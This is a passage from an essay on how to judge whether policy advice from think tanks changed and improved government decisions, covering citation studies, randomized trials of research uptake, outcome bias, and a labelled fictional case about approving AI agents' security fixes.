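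The answers would be less reassuring if the paper were about safety rules for American AI developers. Those rules would affect Anthropic, so Open Philanthropy's ties to the company would bear directly on the advice. Before relying on such a paper, the official should ask CSET whether anyone had stayed out of the project because of a conflict of interest, and get a second opinion from a group that takes no money from Coefficient Giving or the AI companies.

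## Judging whether advice changed policy or improved it

Those seven questions help an official judge advice before using it. Afterwards, someone should check whether the advice changed the decision and whether it made the decision better. The answers can differ, because an adviser may talk a department out of a good plan, or give excellent advice that nobody takes. Think tanks and their donors have some reason to focus on influence, since a new rule is visible at once but its effects may take years to appear.

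### Who cites whom

Researchers can look for influence by counting citations. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, collected about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. The documents came from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations and contained nearly 1 million citations to scientific publications. The researchers set a low threshold for calling a document science-based: it had to cite at least one such publication.

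Government bodies cited think tanks more than any other source of science-based policy documents, and think tanks supplied close to 58% of those that Congress cited. For documents that used no science, government bodies mostly cited each other. The comparison covers only policy documents, so it doesn't show how think tanks compare with the journal articles that officials cite directly.

Congressional committees tended to cite think tanks aligned with the majority party. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a House committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Senate committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democrats, but showed no clear change for right-leaning ones. A 2025 study in *Science*, as reported by The Journalist's Resource, found very little overlap between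 the research that Democrats and Republicans cite.

Think tanks were even more one-sided. Citations within one ideological camp were about five times as common as citations across camps. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while for right-leaning think tanks the ratio was a little over two. The sample had 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones, so the left had more allies to cite, but that difference is too small to explain a ratio of ten. Documents that used science cited their own camp less often. They mostly cited organisations that Kim and colleagues classed as non-ideological, such as RAND, and seldom cited the other side.

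A committee that cites a friendly think tank may have agreed with it already. In *Does citation matter?* (2018), Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues distinguish three ways officials use research: to solve a particular problem, understand an issue differently, or justify something they have already decided. A citation can look the same in all three cases. Newson and colleagues examined 86 government documents on childhood obesity in the Australian state of New South Wales. They often couldn't tell why a document cited a study or whether the study had made any difference, and some documents drew on research without citing it. They had to request 28% of the documents from the health ministry because they weren't public, and they did not look for briefing notes to ministers.

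Kim and colleagues took their documents from Overton, a database of published policy papers. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that Overton detected a scholarly reference in only 7.7% of its 17.5 million documents, and a reference to another policy document in 10.6%. Coverage also varied a lot by country, language and subject.

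Kim and colleagues acknowledge that influence can pass through private briefings, lobbying and changes of job. In all three earlier cases, the most important contacts were classified briefings, White House appointments and privately shared drafts, which a citation count would probably have missed. The data stop on 13 September 2021, more than a year before the limits on chip exports to China and before most of the recent growth in AI policy work. They are good evidence that think tanks matter to American government in general, but they can't show who advises it on AI now.

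### Field trials of advice

Researchers can measure influence directly by choosing at random who gets the advice. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, which several earlier trials had found to increase payment. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned mayors and local tax officials to ask whether their town was using such letters.

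Mayors who choose to attend a session on tax may already be keener to collect it, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the others, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away. Attending raised the chance that a town used the letters by about 10 percentage points, from 32%. The margin of error runs from roughly zero to 20 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The average effect across everyone invited was only about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

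The mayors may have responded to the evidence, or just to hearing about a cheap policy from people they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked just as well. The researchers had chosen a policy that was easy to adopt and not obviously political.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, where a specialist team had helped officials test small changes to government letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities later used a tested version in only 27% of cases.

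The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a measure. They adopted 4 of the 16 measures that had no effect or a harmful one (25%), 6 of the 24 with a positive but statistically uncertain effect (25%), and 10 of the 33 with a clear benefit (30%). Experts surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had expected 11%, 23% and 47%. The study covered only 73 measures, so it could have missed a moderate effect of good evidence. Adoption did rise from 17% among the measures with the smallest effects to 38% among those with the largest, though that could be chance.

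Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing communications (67%) but only 6 of 52 new communications (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, because an office that sends a letter every month can easily change its wording, while a new letter needs someone to organise it. They estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement possible from adopting every measure that worked. When asked what would have helped, city staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

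*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes a trial closer to national policy. It randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to work with researchers on child and family policy or to receive publicly available research materials. About 23% more of the offices in the first group introduced bills that mentioned research. But a bill counted even if it only called for a study, and nobody tested whether the bills were any better. Compared with the other offices, those that worked with researchers came to value research more for understanding issues, but not more for directly shaping policy.

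The nearest equivalent study for AI measured attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some emails gave expert information, others told a story, and a control group got only background on the think tank. One story was about a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, all of which a legislator can do without changing a vote.

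### Why security decisions are different

These trials suit choices that many officials make separately, such as those made by Brazil's more than 5,000 mayors. They cannot evaluate advice on whether to sell a class of chip to China, because only the American president makes that decision and there is no comparison group.

The Brazilian trial also started from a policy that researchers had already tested, so its organisers could assume that adopting the letters was an improvement. Nobody has run trials of export controls on similar pairs of rival countries. Taxpayers who get a reminder either pay or don't, but foreign chip buyers can look for ways round the controls, so a measure that works in its first year may fail by its third.

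Secrecy makes the evidence harder to collect. Hjort and colleagues could telephone a town's tax office and ask what it was doing, but an official who works on a classified programme may not be able to confirm that it exists, let alone explain who proposed it.

The result on inertia may carry over better than the others. For example, an adviser who wants a department to check its AI systems for stolen passwords could add the check to an existing annual security inspection. Advisers could also use random assignment in some of their work. Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, told the Niskanen Center about briefing some 75 state legislators on real bills, with the information each received chosen at random. A think tank with time to brief only ten of twenty interested congressional offices could pick the ten by lot and compare what the two groups did, though it couldn't use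 this method for a single decision by the commerce secretary.

### Good advice and bad outcomes

Even a trial that proves advice influenced policy does not show whether the advice was good. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) tested financial and charitable rewards for walking in Japan. The financial rewards added about 1,000 steps a day, and the charitable ones had no effect. But the 2,400 local officials and company employees the researchers surveyed greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable rewards. Policymakers also cared about results other than walking. So a government may adopt a measure because it is mistaken about the effect, or because it wants something that the evaluator did not measure.

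Waiting to see how things turn out is less help than it seems. Take the safety test from the earlier invented example, which was worth its cost when it cut the chance of harm from 5% to 4%. On 100 such models, the average results would be:

Suppose 100 AI models are tested. Ninety-five would have been harmless anyway, so in those cases the test looks like a waste of money. Four cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so in those cases it looks useless. The remaining model would have caused the harm, but the test prevents it.

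An adviser who recommends the test is right, but in 99 cases out of 100 the test appears to have achieved nothing. In the remaining case, nobody may be able to tell that model from the 95 harmless ones. Advice to skip the test will look sensible 95% of the time.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In five experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found the bias.

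An evaluator can learn something from outcomes about the forecasts behind a decision. Suppose an adviser put the chance of harm at 5% and a critic put it at 50%, and the evaluator initially thought the adviser's figure nine times as likely to be right. If the harm happens, the odds in the adviser's favour fall from 9:1 to 9:10, because the critic had called it ten times as probable. If it doesn't happen, they rise to about 17:1. One disaster is a good reason to doubt the adviser, but not enough to establish which forecast was right.

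Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether advice was good. In the 1950s RAND warned of a surprise attack on American bombers, which never came. The precautions may have deterred it, or the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack, so the advice could have been excellent or unnecessary.

### Can anyone evaluate this kind of work?

In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that formal methods could do much to evaluate advocacy. They compared two American campaigns that had large budgets and used similar tactics. One ended in the health care law of 2010, while the other, for limits on carbon emissions, never got its bill to the Senate floor. They thought the difference might be mainly luck. When a campaign succeeds, several organisations usually claim to have been decisive, though none of them can have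 done it alone.

Teles and Schmitt wanted donors to rely on trained judgement and to assess whole organisations over long periods. This makes sense for a donor with fifty grants, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across that many grants. But they also wanted evaluators to have strong, trusting relationships with the key people in the field. In a field as small as AI policy, those evaluators may well be the advisers' former colleagues.

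A written procedure can't remove luck or judgement, but it can make people commit themselves before they know the result. It has five steps:

1. Before giving the advice, record the forecasts behind it and the reasons for them.
2. At the same time, write down what will probably happen without the advice.
3. After the decision, trace the documents and their dates.
4. Interview people who opposed the decision.
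5. Score the forecasts once the results are in.

### The procedure applied to an invented project

Suppose a department must decide in 2027 whether AI agents may install security fixes on its computers without a person approving each one. Its staff are choosing between allowing this everywhere and keeping the present ban. A think tank team with a $1.2 million grant proposes a mixed plan in which agents would update ordinary office computers by themselves, but a person would approve each change to the systems that pay benefits. In May the deputy secretary adopts it. This example, including its figures, is fictional.

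On 11 January, before its first meeting with officials, the team gives the department's inspector general a dated file of three forecasts about the mixed plan's first six months. The inspector general can later confirm that nobody has altered the file. The team forecasts an 80% chance that urgent fixes will take less than five days on average, because a pilot elsewhere achieved four. It forecasts a 30% chance that an agent will cause an outage of more than four hours on office computers, and a 60% chance that people will reject more than 5% of the changes that agents propose for the benefit systems. The inspector general picks one of the questions so that the team can't choose only easy ones. Department staff answer the same questions that day for comparison.

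Two officials who don't work with the team estimate what the department will do without the team's advice. They give the ban a 50% chance of staying, wider permission 35%, and something like the mixed plan 15%. If nothing else changes, the team could claim to have raised the chance of its plan by up to 85 percentage points.

But in March an AI agent at another department shuts down a payment system for two days, and everyone becomes more cautious. The evaluator asks the two officials again, and they now think that without the team, the department would have had a 50% chance of choosing the mixed plan. So the team can now claim to have raised that chance by at most 50 percentage points. The second estimate is less reliable because the officials made it after the decision, but leaving out the March failure would exaggerate the team's influence.

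The team briefed staff on 2 February, and the mixed plan first appears in a draft dated 16 February. The draft also repeats a mistake in the team's paper, which counted 212 benefit servers instead of 221. A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared good idea, which two people can easily have independently. However, the evaluator finds an email from 29 January in which the deputy secretary asks for "something that keeps a person in charge of payments". The team seems to have worked out the details of an option that the deputy secretary already wanted.

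The evaluator interviews two opponents of the mixed plan. The chief information officer wanted agents everywhere and has no reason to flatter the team. The evaluator asks what settled the decision before mentioning any think tank. The officer cites the failure in March, but adds that the team's list of past outages made the wider plan hard to defend. A security manager who wanted to keep the ban says the team "basically wrote the policy" but can't name a meeting where it changed anyone's mind. Opponents may overstate an outsider's power, as Senator Cruz probably did in his letter about RAND, so the evaluator gives more weight to the officer's specific answer. Based on all the evidence, the evaluator estimates that the team raised the chance of the mixed plan by about 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 5 to 35.

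**Scoring the forecasts.** After six months, urgent fixes take four days on average, no agent has caused a long outage, and people have rejected 3% of the proposed changes. The first forecast came true and the other two did not. Department staff had given the three events chances of 60%, 30% and 40%. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

> Team: (0.20² + 0.30² + 0.60²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16
>
> Staff: (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.40²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.14

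Both the staff and the team forecast better than if they had answered 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the staff are the better forecasters, and a think tank would need dozens, over several projects, to learn much about its own record. Still, these results give no reason to think the department needed the team's forecasts.

### Was the mixed plan better?

Faster fixes don't prove that the mixed plan was the right choice, because allowing agents everywhere would have sped up fixes too. The evaluator has to compare the plan with each alternative. The rejected changes are the best evidence against allowing agents everywhere. Agents proposed 2,000 changes to the benefit systems, and people rejected 60. Engineers try those 60 on a copy of the systems and find that four would have stopped payments. But waiting for approval also left known weaknesses open for longer,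 and the evaluator needs to count any break-ins through them.

The evaluator should also ask two outside reviewers whether the deputy secretary chose well, and show them only the papers that existed in May. This avoids the bias that Baron and Hershey found, because reviewers who don't know about the four dangerous changes can't judge the decision by them.

The value of the advice then depends on both of the original questions:

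> Value of the advice = change in the chance of the decision × how much better the decision was than the likely alternative

Suppose the evaluator puts the benefit of the mixed plan at $15 million. With the central estimate of 20 points, the advice was worth $3 million (0.20 × $15 million), more than the $1.2 million grant. With the lowest estimate of 5 points, it was worth only $750,000, less than the grant. If delays in approval had let in an attacker and made the plan $15 million worse than the alternative, the same 20 points of influence would have done $3 million of harm. A think tank that reports only its influence therefore doesn't show whether its advice helped or did harm.

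Both figures are rough, and the $15 million may be hard to defend. For a decision on chip exports, the evaluator might not be able to put a credible value on the result, and would then have to report the advice's effect on the decision and the quality of the reasoning separately.

An evaluator should also return after two or three years, because a policy that a new deputy secretary drops in 2028 will have produced less than its supporters expected. Teles and Schmitt made the same point about laws that campaigners celebrated and later Congresses dismantled. The think tank should evaluate every project this way, including those that no department took up. If it evaluates only the one success among twenty attempts, its donors will learn little about what the other nineteen cost.

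When decisions are secret, cleared staff in the inspector general's office could keep the forecasts and run the interviews. The public might see only the scores and a sentence on whether the advice had changed anything. Outsiders would learn much less than from a published evaluation, and they would have to trust the inspector general. But the scores would make it harder for an adviser with five years of bad forecasts to keep claiming that the evidence of success is classified.
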